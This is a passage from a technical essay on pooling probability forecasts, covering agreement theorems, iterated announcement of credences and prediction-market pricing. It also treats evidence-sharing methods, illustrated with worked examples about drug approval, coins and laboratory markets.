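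The minimal pivot can also fall below zero when probabilities are very low. If a panel's reports average 2% and its meta-predictions average 5%, the pivot is −1%. Rilling replaced such results with the nearest possible probability, here 0%, but no one should accept 0% as the chance of a disaster. The same calculation in log-odds gives 0.8%, but Rilling's guarantee does not cover that version.

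## Trading probabilities back and forth until they agree

Forecasters can also do the pooling themselves. They tell each other their probabilities, revise them based on what they hear, and repeat until nobody's probability changes.

Suppose the three drug forecasters state their probabilities in turn, and each knows what kinds of evidence the other two have. The first says 50%. The second infers that the first has a favourable private item, because with an unfavourable one the first would have said 22%. This doubles the second forecaster's odds from 1:1 to 2:1, so she says 67%. The third knows that the second would have said 36% with an unfavourable item, so she infers that both colleagues have favourable items and says 80%. The first two then move to 80% as well, so all three reach the right answer without describing any evidence.

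The participants can also separate out shared evidence when an outsider can't. An outsider who has only the totals of Satopää's two experts can't tell how much of each comes from the intern's prediction that both saw. But when the first expert announces her total, the second can subtract the shared prediction and add the rest to his own total, which gives the ideal forecast.

### Aumann's theorem

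In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), Aumann proved that two people must hold the same credence in an event if they have a common prior, update on their own evidence by Bayes's theorem, and have common knowledge of each other's credences. Even when they agree, their evidence can be quite different.

Something is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that she knows it, and so on without end. If two people see each other watching a car crash, the crash is common knowledge, but if they watch from separate windows, neither knows that the other knows about it. Aumann notes that people can make their credences common knowledge by telling each other and trusting what they hear.

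The proof starts with the smallest set of possible states of the world that Ann and Ben commonly know to contain the true one. Ann's evidence divides this set into groups, and she can't tell apart the states within a group. Her credence in the event must be the same in every group, say 40%, or it would not be common knowledge. The event therefore has a probability of 40% in the whole set. By the same argument, Ben's credence equals the event's probability in the set, which is also 40% for him because he and Ann have the same prior.

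Two people can know each other's credences and still disagree. In an example from Aumann, four states, W, X, Y and Z, are equally likely, and the event happens in W and Z. Ann learns only whether the state is one of W and X or one of Y and Z. Ben learns only whether it is Z. If the true state is W, Ann's credence in the event is 1/2 and Ben's is 1/3, and each can work out the other's. But Ben doesn't know that Ann knows his credence. He can't rule out Y, and in Y she would not know whether he had learned that the state was Z and was certain of the event.

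Ann and Ben can resolve this disagreement by telling each other their probabilities. When Ben says 1/3, Ann learns nothing and still says 1/2. If the state were Y, she would have used his answer to rule out Z and said 0. Since she said 1/2, Ben can rule out Y and moves to 1/2.

### What each announcement rules out

In *We Can't Disagree Forever*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) proved that if there are finitely many possible pieces of evidence, two people with a common prior who keep announcing and revising their credences will eventually agree. Each announcement rules out the states in which the speaker would have given a different number.

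Suppose that nine states are equally likely, the event happens in states 3 and 4, and the true state is 1. Ann can tell only which of the groups {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {7, 8, 9} contains the true state. Ben's groups are {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8} and {9}.

| Announcement | What the speaker would have said in other states | States ruled out | States left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann: 1/3 | 0 in states 7, 8 and 9 | 7, 8, 9 | 1 to 6 |
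| Ben: 1/2 | 0 in states 5 and 6 | 5, 6 | 1 to 4 |
| Ann: 1/3 | 1 in state 4 | 4 | 1 to 3 |
| Ben: 1/3 | The same in every remaining state | None | 1 to 3 |

Ann says 1/3 twice, but only the second time helps Ben. In state 4 she would also have said 1/3 at first, because she could not have told 4 from 5 and 6. Ben's 1/2 would then have ruled out 5 and 6, and she would have been certain of the event. When she repeats 1/3, Ben can therefore rule out state 4. Someone with both people's evidence would also say 1/3, whereas averaging their opening numbers would have given 42%.

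The process must end because there are only finitely many states to rule out. Once neither person's announcement rules out anything more, both credences are common knowledge, and by Aumann's theorem they are equal.

Two people may reach agreement suddenly, without first moving closer. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that for any number of steps, there is a case in which two people repeat the same conflicting credences until the last step and then agree. In *Rational Dialogues* (2023), they went further and proved that any finite sequence of credences could come from two ideal Bayesians, as long as nobody disagrees with a person who has just said 0 or 1.

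In one of their examples, two people both say 1/4 twice and then both say 3/4. The first announcement reveals nothing. Each of the next three rules out states in which the speaker would have been certain, until only states that support 3/4 remain. A panel that stops as soon as its members agree could therefore stop too early, and an observer can't show from the transcript alone that the speakers were irrational.

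### Agreement that leaves evidence unused

Two people can agree on a probability without having pooled their evidence. Suppose Ann sees one of the two coins from the earlier example, Ben sees the other, and each states the probability that the coins differ. Both say 50% whatever they see, so they agree from the start but learn nothing from each other's announcements. If Ann instead said that her coin landed heads, Ben would know whether the coins differ.

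Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis call such cases rare and prove that, with probability 1, their process reaches the pooled answer in one step. An online review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* explains why with dice. Two people each roll a die in private and estimate the chance that the numbers match. With fair dice, both say 1/6 whatever they roll. But if the six faces have slightly different probabilities, from 16.4% to 17.0%, each person's estimate reveals which face she rolled, so the other person knows whether the dice match.

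This works only if people report their probabilities very precisely and listeners know exactly what to infer from each one. Anyone who rounded to the nearest percentage point would say 17% for nearly every face. Unpooled evidence is therefore probably more common among people than among ideal Bayesians.

The same review has an example that is more relevant to shared evidence. A coin is equally likely to be one that lands heads 90% of the time or one that lands heads 10% of the time. It is flipped twice, and Ann and Ben each see one flip, chosen at random. Each knows which flip they saw, but not which the other saw. Both see heads, so both have a credence of 90% that the coin favours heads.

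When Ann says 90%, Ben infers that she also saw heads and moves to 94%. If they saw the same flip, the right answer is 90%. If they saw different flips, it is 98.8%. The exchange settles on 94%, the average of the two answers weighted by the probability of each case. Announcing more probabilities can't improve it, because Ann and Ben would say the same things in either case. To do better, they would have to tell each other which flip they saw.

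Aumann describes a similar problem with a coin whose bias could equally well take any value. A person who sees one head in one toss gives the next toss a 2/3 chance of heads, and so does a person who sees three heads in four. If Ann says 2/3 and Ben says 1/3, the right answer is 1/2 if both have seen the same number of tosses, but 57% if Ann has seen four and Ben only one. To interpret each other's numbers, they need a prior for how many tosses each of them saw. The theorem still guarantees that they will eventually agree, but they may disagree for a while first.

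### When agreement means accuracy

*Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) gives a condition similar to Neyman and Roughgarden's projective substitutes. Two people's evidence is substitutable if one person's evidence improves a forecast less for somebody who already knows the other's. This condition also excludes cases like the two coins.

Two drug forecasters' private items pass the test. Among drugs with an encouraging summary, learning one item lowers the expected Brier score by 0.0185 for someone who knows neither and by 0.0160 for someone who already knows the other.

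The condition must also hold at every stage of the conversation, however much each person has already revealed. If it does, two people who are close to agreement must also be close to the answer that their combined evidence supports. The proof goes roughly as follows:

1. Divide the scale of possible estimates into narrow bands. If Ann and Ben nearly agree, their estimates usually fall in the same band, so Ben would learn little from hearing which band Ann's estimate is in.
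2. Someone who knew that band could already predict Ann's estimate closely, and would gain little from seeing the evidence behind it.
3. By the substitutes condition, Ben would gain even less from seeing that evidence, because he also has his own. He must already be close to the pooled answer.

Kong and Schoenebeck found a related condition. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) describes it as requiring the two people's evidence to be independent given the true state. The drug forecasters' private items also meet this condition.

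The choice of distance measure matters for rare events. If one expert gives a catastrophe a probability of one in ten billion and another gives it one in a hundred, the squared difference is tiny, but the experts disagree enormously. Frongillo and colleagues therefore extend their result to other measures of distance, including the Kullback–Leibler divergence, under which these two probabilities are far apart.

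### How many messages it takes

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that agreement takes finitely many steps, but those steps could still take more than a lifetime. In *The Complexity of Agreement*, Aaronson found a limit that doesn't depend on how much the two people know. Their probabilities will be within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ, after at most 1/(δε²) messages. For example, they need at most 64 messages to have at least a 75% chance of being within 25 percentage points of each other.

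Aaronson's argument tracks the average square of the latest estimate, taken over all the states that might be true:

1. This average can't exceed 1, because estimates lie between 0 and 1.
2. When Ann announces her estimate, Ben combines it with his own evidence. The average square of his new estimate exceeds that of hers by the mean squared gap between the two.
3. While the gap is larger than ε with a probability of at least δ, each message therefore adds more than δε².
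4. This can happen at most 1/(δε²) times before the average reaches 1.

People don't have to exchange exact numbers. Aaronson proves a limit of the same form, with a larger constant, when each person reports only whether their estimate is "high", "low" or "medium" relative to that of an onlooker who has heard the conversation but has no private evidence.

He also concludes that if Ben says there is a 5% chance that useful quantum computers will exist by 2050 and Ann replies 90%, she should expect Ben's next estimate to average 90%. In an ordinary argument, Ben might move only to 10% or 15%, out of politeness. The conclusion is correct on average over all the situations in which Ann would say 90%, but Ann's own expectation can differ. In the nine-state example, she says 1/3 while knowing that Ben will answer 1/2.

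People may also agree quickly on an action that brings them very little reward. Bedaywi and colleagues consider two people who share what they know to choose an action and who receive the same reward, at most 1. They construct cases in which the best conversation needs k bits, but the two people agree on an action immediately and get a reward of no more than 2^(−k/2), which is about 0.03 when k is 10.

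Bedaywi and colleagues also study lasting agreement, the point after which the agreed action never changes. Lasting agreement guarantees a reward of at least the same 2 to the power of −k/2, but reaching it can take a number of steps proportional to the number of things each person might have observed. With 1,024 possible observations, a person could instead state hers in 10 bits.

### Exchange without a prior

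Ideal Bayesians need a prior over every possible state and every kind of evidence the other person might have, and no doctor has one when talking to a diagnostic program. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) replaces the prior with a long run of cases whose outcomes both parties later learn. For each case, the doctor and the program take turns announcing predictions without sharing their observations.

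Each party only has to learn from its own record. For example, across all the cases in which the program said 30% and the doctor answered 40%, no model in a chosen class that uses only the doctor's observations should have done better than always saying 40%. If both parties meet this standard, some round of the conversation produces predictions that neither could improve with its own models.

These predictions are also as accurate as those of the best model that uses both parties' observations, provided that a weak learning condition holds. The condition is that whenever a joint model can beat a constant prediction, some model that uses only one party's observations also beats it, at least slightly. The two coins fail this condition because neither coin alone improves on a constant prediction.

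Collina and colleagues also apply the result to ideal Bayesians. Whatever their prior, two Bayesians who agree are at least as accurate as the best linear function of all their observations. For the two coins, that function is a constant 50%, so the guarantee is only that they do at least as well as always saying 50%. For Satopää's experts, the ideal forecast is a sum, which is linear, so experts who agree must reach it. But the version for real learners needs many resolved cases, which people facing a single unprecedented question don't have.

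### Repeated averaging

People can also reach agreement without making any inferences about each other's evidence. In Morris DeGroot's 1974 model, each person repeatedly replaces their credence with a weighted average of everyone's, using the same weights each time. Suppose Ann says 20%, Ben says 80%, and each gives two-thirds of the weight to their own figure. They move to 40% and 60%, then to 47% and 53%, and converge on 50%.

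The result is a weighted average of the opening credences, so it has all the faults of linear pooling. It also gives more weight to stubborn people. If Ann gives her own figure 80% of the weight and Ben gives his only 50%, they converge on 37%. Ann's opening credence gets five-sevenths of the weight in that result, even if Ben has better evidence.

If three drug forecasters repeatedly average their probabilities, they all settle on 50%. A Bayesian exchange takes them to 80%, because each works out what evidence the others must have seen to give their probabilities. The reviewer of *We Can't Disagree Forever* points out that moving towards someone else's probability without working this out is haggling. The reviewer also admits that people often can't make this inference, and hear "70%" without knowing what evidence it implies.

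### Objections to the premises

People who respect each other disagree all the time, so at least one of Aumann's premises must usually be false. The common prior is the premise most often doubted. Aumann reports the economist John Harsanyi's argument for it, that people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aumann concedes that one might treat his theorem as evidence against this view, since it predicts agreement that we don't see.

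Aaronson defends the premise that people have the same prior with an argument he credits to Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson. If two people have different priors, something caused the difference, such as different teachers. Before that influence, they had the same prior, so what they now call priors are credences they formed by updating on different experiences. If the cause is their genes, each should ask why the genes she happened to get deserve more trust than the other person's.

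But this argument assumes that two people's probabilities differ only because their evidence does. A teacher may give a pupil facts, which the pupil can pass on to others. The teacher may also shape how much weight the pupil gives to facts of a certain kind, and in that case the pupil has no observation to share.

Treating such differences as evidence can go badly wrong. Two of the analysts read the same trial summary differently and reported 33% and 53%. Suppose each assumes that the other read the summary as she did and so must have additional, private evidence. The first concludes that the second has favourable evidence and moves to 53%, while the second concludes that the first has unfavourable evidence and moves to 33%, which leaves them still 20 points apart.

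Yang and Brandenburger (2026) show in *Conditional Probability Spaces and the Structure of Agreement* that Aumann's conclusion needs less than a full common prior. It mainly requires that two people would hold the same probabilities if they had the same information, along with some conditions on how each person's certainty relates to her information. Their result doesn't help the two analysts, who have the same information and disagree about what it shows.

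Another explanation Aumann considers is that people think others make mistakes in updating, including the systematic biases that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman documented. A listener who suspects a mistake has less reason to think the other person's number reflects evidence. If the mistakes have a known pattern, the listener can correct for them as a supra-Bayesian would, but people rarely agree about whose judgement is biased. Aaronson cites a study in which 94% of professors considered themselves better than their average colleague.

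Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian (2026), in *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems*, prove that when two people's credences are only approximately common knowledge, the gap between those credences still has a limit, which shrinks as the approximation improves. Their results also cover conversations over a noisy channel. The two people must still share a prior and update correctly, so the results address the worry about imperfect communication but not the one about biased reasoning.

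Dishonesty does more damage to an exchange than to an average. Suppose the first drug forecaster's private item is unfavourable, so her honest figure is 22%, but she says 50% because she wants the group to favour approval. Her colleagues, who both have favourable items, infer that she has one too, and the exchange takes them to 80%, when the evidence supports 53%. The same lie would raise a plain average by only 9 points, from 41% to 50%.

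## Prediction-market prices compared with averaged opinions

In a prediction market, a forecaster bets money on her probability, so she has a financial reason not to misstate it that she lacks in conversation. The usual contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise, and people commonly read a price of 62 cents as a probability of 62%. That price may pool private evidence better than an average of opinions does, depending on what traders learn from it.

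### The price when traders ignore it

Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, calculate the market price when traders don't change their beliefs in response to it. They assume logarithmic utility, under which doubling one's money adds as much utility as halving it removes.

1. A trader has wealth y and gives the event probability q. If she buys x contracts at price π, she ends with y + x(1 − π) if the event happens and y − xπ if it doesn't.
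2. She chooses x to maximise q log(y + x(1 − π)) + (1 − q) log(y − xπ). The best choice is x = y(q − π) / (π(1 − π)), and a negative x means that she sells.
3. For every contract that someone buys, someone else sells one, so the traders' values of x sum to zero. The factor π(1 − π) is the same for everyone and drops out, so the values of y(q − π) also sum to zero.
4. The price is therefore the sum of the traders' yq divided by the sum of their y.

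If traders maximize expected log wealth, the market price is the average of their beliefs, weighted by wealth. If Ann has $100 and thinks an event is 30% likely, and Ben has $300 and thinks it is 70% likely, a contract that pays $1 if the event happens will trade at 60 cents, and Ben will buy 125 of them from Ann.

Such a price is a linear pool and has the same faults. If the three drug forecasters all said 50% and ignored each other's forecasts, the price would be 50 cents and nobody would trade, although their combined evidence supports 80%.

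The weights do improve as events resolve. By the formula in step 2, a trader's wealth is multiplied by q/π if the event happens and by (1 − q)/(1 − π) if it doesn't. If Ann and Ben's event happens, Ann is left with $50 and Ben has $350. This is Raiffa's rule for updating the weights of a linear pool, with money as the weights. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) shows that over many markets the price reacts as if by Bayes's theorem and does nearly as well as the best single trader. That is what a group needs if one member is right and nobody knows which, but it does not combine what several members know.

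### Manski's objection

Prices need not equal the mean belief. Manski (2005), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, considers traders who care only about expected winnings, so each bets her whole budget whenever the price differs from her belief. At a price of 33 cents, a dollar buys three contracts on the event but only one and a half against it, so the two sides balance only if twice as many people bet against the event as on it. The price is then the 67th percentile of the traders' beliefs, which may be far from their mean.

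In this model, a price of π is consistent with any mean belief between π² and 2π − π². A price of 50 cents could go with a mean anywhere between 25% and 75%. The lower extreme requires a strange group, in which half the traders are certain the event won't happen and the other half think its probability is only just above 50%.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz reply that real traders are more cautious, and that cautious traders stake amounts roughly proportional to the gap between belief and price, at least when the gap is below 10 to 20 points. If beliefs are spread evenly over a 10-point range, the price is typically within a point of the mean belief. It strays further from the mean when beliefs are more dispersed or the price is near zero or a dollar. Traders less cautious than logarithmic utility implies pull the price toward 50 cents, and more cautious ones push it away.

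Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) argued, in response to an early draft of Manski's paper, that a price does not have to equal the mean belief to be a good forecast. If it did equal the mean, it would be only as good a forecast as the average of those beliefs.

Another of Manski's results matters more for pooling. Suppose every trader moves her belief part of the way toward the price. Nobody crosses from one side of the price to the other, so the same people make the same bets and the price doesn't change. Compromising with the price therefore adds no information to it, and traders have to work out what evidence the price reflects.

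### Traders who learn from the price

Nine of the ten people in an earlier example had read the same article and said 80%, and the tenth had equally strong contrary evidence and said 20%. The average was 74%, but the right answer was 50%. Suppose instead that they trade a contract that opens at 50 cents, and that everyone knows how the evidence is arranged. One reader of the article buys until the price is 80 cents. The other eight can see that the price now reflects the article, so they have nothing to add. The tenth combines his own evidence with the evidence implied by the price and sells until the price falls to 50 cents, with each piece of evidence counted once.

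A market scoring rule, devised by the economist Robin Hanson, lets a small group trade this way without waiting for someone to take the other side. Ostrovsky (2012), in *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders*, describes the steps:

1. An automated market maker posts an opening forecast.
2. A trader replaces it with her own forecast, which everyone sees.
3. The others take turns to revise the current forecast or leave it alone, as many times as they like.
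4. Once the outcome is known, each revision earns the score of the new forecast minus the score of the forecast it replaced.

For the three drug forecasters, suppose the market maker opens at the 33% that the public summary supports and pays $100 times the improvement in Brier score:

| Trader | Revision | If the drug wins approval | If it fails | Expected gain, by her own probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
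| First | 33% to 50% | +$19.44 | −$13.89 | $2.78 |
| Second | 50% to 67% | +$13.89 | −$19.44 | $2.78 |
| Third | 67% to 80% | +$7.11 | −$19.56 | $1.78 |

A trader expects to gain $100 times the square of the distance she moves the forecast. Someone who repeats the current forecast earns nothing, so only the first person to use shared evidence profits from it, and people with stronger private evidence can expect to earn more. The market maker covers the winnings but can never lose more than $44.44 here, because the payments add up to the score of the last forecast minus the score of the first. Some such subsidy is necessary because, as Ostrovsky notes, people who reason perfectly would not trade without a source of profits.

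Traders may also bluff, moving the forecast the wrong way so they can profit later from correcting it. Ostrovsky cites a 2007 result that, under a logarithmic score, it is an equilibrium for all traders to report their honest probabilities at each turn if their evidence is independent given the truth. Without that independence, a trader can sometimes do better by misreporting.

### Ostrovsky's condition

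Ostrovsky proves that whether prices eventually reach the pooled answer depends on a property of the contract called separability. A contract is non-separable if, under some prior, its value is uncertain and yet every trader expects the same value whatever she has seen. All other contracts are separable. The two-coin example is the standard non-separable case, since everyone always says 50% and nobody can profit by moving the price.

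If a contract is separable, its price converges to the value that the traders' pooled evidence supports. This holds for every prior and in every equilibrium, including those in which traders bluff. If it is non-separable, there is at least one prior and one equilibrium in which the price goes wrong. The argument for the positive result runs as follows:

1. Imagine an observer who sees only the trades and updates on them. Her beliefs must eventually settle down.
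2. Suppose they settle while she still thinks that the contract could have two different values.
3. Separability then implies that some trader's evidence gives her an expected value different from the price.
4. She could profit by revising the forecast in any late round. In equilibrium nobody passes up such a profit, so the beliefs can't have settled there.

Contracts whose value rises with the sum of the traders' signals are always separable. The drug contract meets this condition because the pooled log-odds are a sum, and a trader who cares only about expected winnings values an 80% chance of $1 at 80 cents.

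An organiser usually can't check the condition, though, because it depends on who knows what, as Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2026) point out in *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition*. They prove that if traders can buy extra information cheaply enough, prices reach the right value for any contract that pays a different amount in every possible state of the world, whoever is trading. But a yes-or-no contract pays only two amounts. If at least two states lead to each answer, the price can still fail to reach the right value under some arrangements of evidence, even when information costs almost nothing.

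The result also assumes that traders hold precise probabilities. Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2019) show that markets in separable contracts can fail to pool all the evidence when some traders have imprecise beliefs and dislike that imprecision. The market maker's opening price then affects how much evidence the market pools. They confirmed this in a laboratory experiment.

### Private evidence in laboratory markets

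Experimenters can check how much evidence a price reflects because they hand out the evidence themselves. In Plott and Sunder's 1988 paper, *Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information in Laboratory Security Markets*, traders exchanged an asset whose value depended on which of three states, X, Y or Z, was true. If X was true, the experimenters told half the traders that it was not Y and the other half that it was not Z, so the traders' combined information identified X.

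Suppose an asset is equally likely to be worth 50, 240 or 490 francs (the laboratory currency), and its true value is 50. Traders who know only that it isn't 240 expect 270, and those who know only that it isn't 490 expect 145. These beliefs average 207.5. But anyone who had been told that it isn't 50 would expect 365 and would pay 300. When nobody does, traders can infer that no one was told "not 50", and so the asset is worth 50.

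Plott and Sunder found that prices pooled the evidence when each state had its own contract and when a single asset paid everyone the same. Prices did not pool the evidence in their third design, where a single asset paid different amounts to different people.

In *Reconsidering Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information*, Corgnet, Deck and colleagues (2020) repeated the two successful designs in a preregistered study with 144 students and four times as much data. The results did not replicate. In the last rounds, prices were no closer to the pooled value than to the values predicted for traders who learn nothing from prices. They then ran eight sessions of twelve people that combined both features, separate contracts and the same payoffs for everyone. In all eight, prices were closer to the pooled value than to the price expected of traders who use only their own evidence,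 ending on average about 48 francs from the first and 127 francs from the second. But the distance from the pooled value ranged from 0.4 to 108 francs, and the researchers advise caution until someone replicates this result too.

Separate contracts probably help by making inference easier. Someone who knows that X is false will sell the X contract at any positive price, and everyone else can infer what she knows from a price near zero.

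*Collective intelligence in science* describes an experiment that also shows how hard this inference is. Traders tried to work out the order in which three genes activate each other. When each trader's evidence was private and reached others only through prices, the market failed to pool it in half the cases. The final price was right every time when the experimenters made the same evidence public. The traders could evaluate the evidence once they had it, so the failures came from having to infer it from prices.

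### Markets against polls

In field comparisons, whether market prices are more accurate than averaged opinions depends heavily on how the opinions are averaged. In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), Atanasov and colleagues reported on 261 events from the Good Judgment Project's tournament, where the organisers had randomly assigned forecasters to trade in a market or to state probabilities in a poll. Market prices were more accurate than the plain mean of the polled forecasts. But polls of people working in teams were more accurate than the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to forecasters with better records, and then extremized the result. The polls' advantage was greatest early in long-running questions.

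Prices therefore contained evidence that the plain mean underweighted, and a corrected mean could recover at least as much. In *Are markets more accurate than polls?* (Dana and colleagues, 2019), each trader stated a probability before every trade. When pooled statistically, these probabilities were at least as accurate as the prices. Combining the two was significantly more accurate than using prices alone, so the traders had information that the prices did not reflect.

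Large exchanges now provide far more data on prices, although without matching polls. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, analysed 353 million trades on 429,000 contracts from Kalshi, a regulated American exchange, and Polymarket, which runs on a blockchain. For each group of trades, Le estimated the number by which to multiply the price's log-odds so that it matches how often the events happened. It works like an extremizing factor measured from 50%, so a value above 1 means that prices were too cautious and a value below 1 that they were too extreme. These are some of the figures for Kalshi:

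| Subject | Last hour | 1 to 2 days before | 2 days to a week before | More than a month before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.52 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.04 | 1.74 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.97 | 1.20 | 1.37 |

When a political contract traded at 75 cents, the event happened about 89% of the time, compared with 69% for weather contracts at the same price. Political prices on Polymarket were also too close to 50%.

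We would expect a price that works like an average of partly private evidence to be too close to 50%. But traders who are less cautious than logarithmic utility implies would also compress prices, and Le's analysis can't tell these causes apart. On Kalshi, political trades of more than 100 contracts had a factor of 1.74, against 1.19 for trades of a single contract, so the largest bets were made at the most compressed prices. This fits poorly with the idea that people stake more when they know more, though the pattern was not robust on Polymarket. Le also estimates that about half the variation among the factors is noise, because many trades depend on the same event.

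Evidence can't enter a price if the person who holds it doesn't trade. On Manifold, where people bet play money, users often open markets about their own goals, such as finishing a thesis draft by Friday. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Crowds Believe in You*, compared 6,150 of these with markets about outside events. On average, final prices were 4.4 percentage points too high for personal goals but only 0.9 points too high for outside events. The overstatement appeared within a day of trading, even in markets where the person whose goal it was never traded. Later, orders from the people whose goals were at stake accounted for 38% of the price's movement toward the eventual outcome, compared with 9% for the creators of markets about outside events. A correction learned from earlier markets improved later forecasts by only 1.5%, because prices mostly didn't separate the people who would succeed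 from those who wouldn't.

### Disasters and distant dates

Wolfers and Zitzewitz assume that the event affects traders' wealth only through their bets. Catastrophes break this assumption. Let s be the value of a dollar if the event happens, relative to its value if it doesn't. A trader who gives the event probability q gains from a small purchase at price π only if q × s × (1 − π) is greater than (1 − q) × π. The highest price she will pay therefore satisfies

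π / (1 − π) = s × q / (1 − q)

The value of money if the event happens, relative to its value if it doesn't, is s. It multiplies the odds just as a likelihood ratio would, but it is not evidence about the event. Suppose a trader thinks a disaster has a 10% chance and is offered a contract that pays $1 if it happens. If money would be worth half as much to her afterwards, because banks might have failed or she might be dead, she will pay 5 cents. If she would be poor and money would be worth twice as much, she will pay 18 cents. If nobody would be alive to collect, s is zero and she will pay nothing, whether she thinks the chance of extinction is one in a million or nine in ten.

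A distant resolution date distorts prices even when the winners will be alive to collect. Suppose a contract pays $1 in 20 years if an event has happened, a safe investment pays 4% a year, and the exchange pays no interest on stakes. Someone who gives the event a 5% chance and plans to hold the contract to the end would pay at most 2 cents for it. If she bets against the event, she puts up $1 minus the price for a 95% chance of $1 in 20 years. That chance is worth 43 cents today, so she would bet against the event only if the price were at least 57 cents. At any price from 3 to 56 cents, she has no reason to trade on what she knows.

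An exchange could fix this by paying interest on stakes. But the contract would still resolve only once, in 20 years, so wealth could not shift toward the better forecasters in the meantime. Traders who planned to sell early would be betting on what later traders will think. Le's data offer little guidance about such contracts because they group together all horizons beyond one month.

### Questions that never resolve

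Some questions have no date at which anyone can establish the answer. Besides the schemes that Lehmann reviews, which pay for answers according to what others say, researchers have proposed markets that resolve themselves. *Collective intelligence in science* sets out one for scientific hypotheses:

1. Every participant starts with the same amount of play money and can post evidence in a chat.
2. They trade a contract on the hypothesis.
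3. When trading closes, a random draw decides which side wins, with the chance of "yes" equal to the final price.
4. The organisers give out real rewards in proportion to the play money that each person ends up with.

A contract is then worth the final price on average, so a participant profits by buying before the price rises. In the paper's example, a hypothesis and two alternatives each start with a probability of one in three. One expert can rule out the first alternative, and another can rule out the second. The first expert buys a contract on the hypothesis at 33 cents and posts her evidence, which raises the price to 50 cents. The second buys at 50 cents and posts his evidence, which raises the price to $1. Because both experts gain by disclosing their evidence, nobody has to infer it from a number.

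However, the payments don't depend on whether the hypothesis is true. If everyone expected a final price of 90 cents for a bad reason, buying at 80 would be profitable, and the draw would usually reward it. The proposal relies on participants examining the evidence in the chat and trading on what it supports. The paper argues that they would, based partly on the gene experiment, in which prices were right whenever the evidence was public. But the market in that experiment paid according to the true answer.

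## Exchanging reasons instead of numbers

Prices in the gene experiment were reliable only when the traders could see one another's evidence. Forecasters can also tell each other what they know as well as what they conclude. The case for doing so has four steps:

1. A probability compresses the evidence behind it into one number.
2. Different bodies of evidence can produce the same number.
3. The right pooled probability depends on the evidence, including how much of it the forecasters share.
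4. People who exchange their evidence can therefore reach a pooled probability that no formula could calculate from their numbers alone.

The drug example illustrated the third step. The fourth step also requires that people can put their evidence into words and have reason to believe each other.

### Thirty heads in a hundred tosses

Babic, Gaba and colleagues (2025), in *Resolute and Correlated Bayesians*, illustrate the second step with a coin. Ahmed has seen 30 heads in 100 tosses, and Beatrice has seen 3 in 10. Ignoring priors, both put the chance of heads on the next toss at 30%, so any average of their estimates is also 30%. If they watched different tosses, together they have seen 33 heads in 110, but if Ahmed also saw all of Beatrice's tosses, they have seen 30 in 100.

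The amount of evidence behind each credence matters as soon as more arrives. Suppose the next ten tosses all land heads. Ahmed moves to 40 in 110, or 36%, and Beatrice to 13 in 20, or 65%. Their plain average is now 51%, but if the earlier tosses they watched were different, their combined record is 43 in 120, or 36%.

It also matters immediately if their estimates differ. If Beatrice had seen 7 heads in her 10 tosses, the average of their estimates would be 50%, but the combined record would be 37 heads in 110 tosses, or 34%.

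Babic and colleagues call the weight of evidence behind a credence its resilience. They measure it with a beta distribution, whose two parameters work like counts of heads and tails already seen. Counts of 1 and 1 give a credence of 50%, and so do counts of 10 and 10. After 6 heads in 10 more tosses, the first credence rises to 58% and the second to only 53%. A forecaster could report her resilience along with her credence, but those two figures would not show which tosses she and another forecaster had both seen.

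### Two ways to combine evidence

Babic and colleagues propose an "evidence-first" method, in which the group lists its observations, counts each one once, and then calculates a probability. If Ahmed and Beatrice had seen four of the same tosses, one of which landed heads, the group would have 30 + 3 − 1 = 32 heads in 100 + 10 − 4 = 106 tosses. The group then combines this record with the members' priors to get a single distribution for the coin's bias. When the evidence is independent and the prior is uniform, the method is equivalent to Upco.

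The method suits people who can discuss their evidence. Two doctors who both took a patient's temperature and each ran a different test can easily see which results they share, but someone who receives only two analysts' predictions can't tell what evidence the analysts share. Babic and colleagues concede that their method then gives no procedure for combining the predictions, but they argue that it can still show which combinations are reasonable. For example, Ahmed's 30 heads in 100 flips and Beatrice's 7 in 10 give a combined figure between 29% and 35%, depending on which flips they both saw, so the 50% average is wrong whatever the overlap.

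Eder's fine-grained method also deals with people who reason differently from the same evidence. She describes each person by two things: her total evidence, and her reasoning commitments, which are the probabilities she would assign given any body of evidence. The method has three steps:

1. Join everyone's evidence into one body, in which an item that several people hold appears once.
2. Take a weighted average of the members' reasoning commitments, with more weight on people who are better at judging evidence.
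3. Calculate what the averaged commitments imply, given the joined evidence.

In an earlier example, two forecasters started from priors of 20% and 50%, and each found a private item of evidence that doubled her odds. Eder's method averages the priors, giving 35%, and then applies both items, which raises the odds from 7:13 to 28:13, or 68%. Using a geometric average of the priors, as Dietrich and List suggest, gave 67%. The type of average hardly matters here because it affects only the priors, and both methods count each item in full.

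A group that separates its members' evidence from their reasoning can also judge their competence at each. Eder describes an experimental physicist who is excellent at gathering data but poor at interpreting them, and a theoretical physicist with the opposite strengths. A group should want the experimenter's data and the theorist's judgement, but no weighting of their two credences can combine them.

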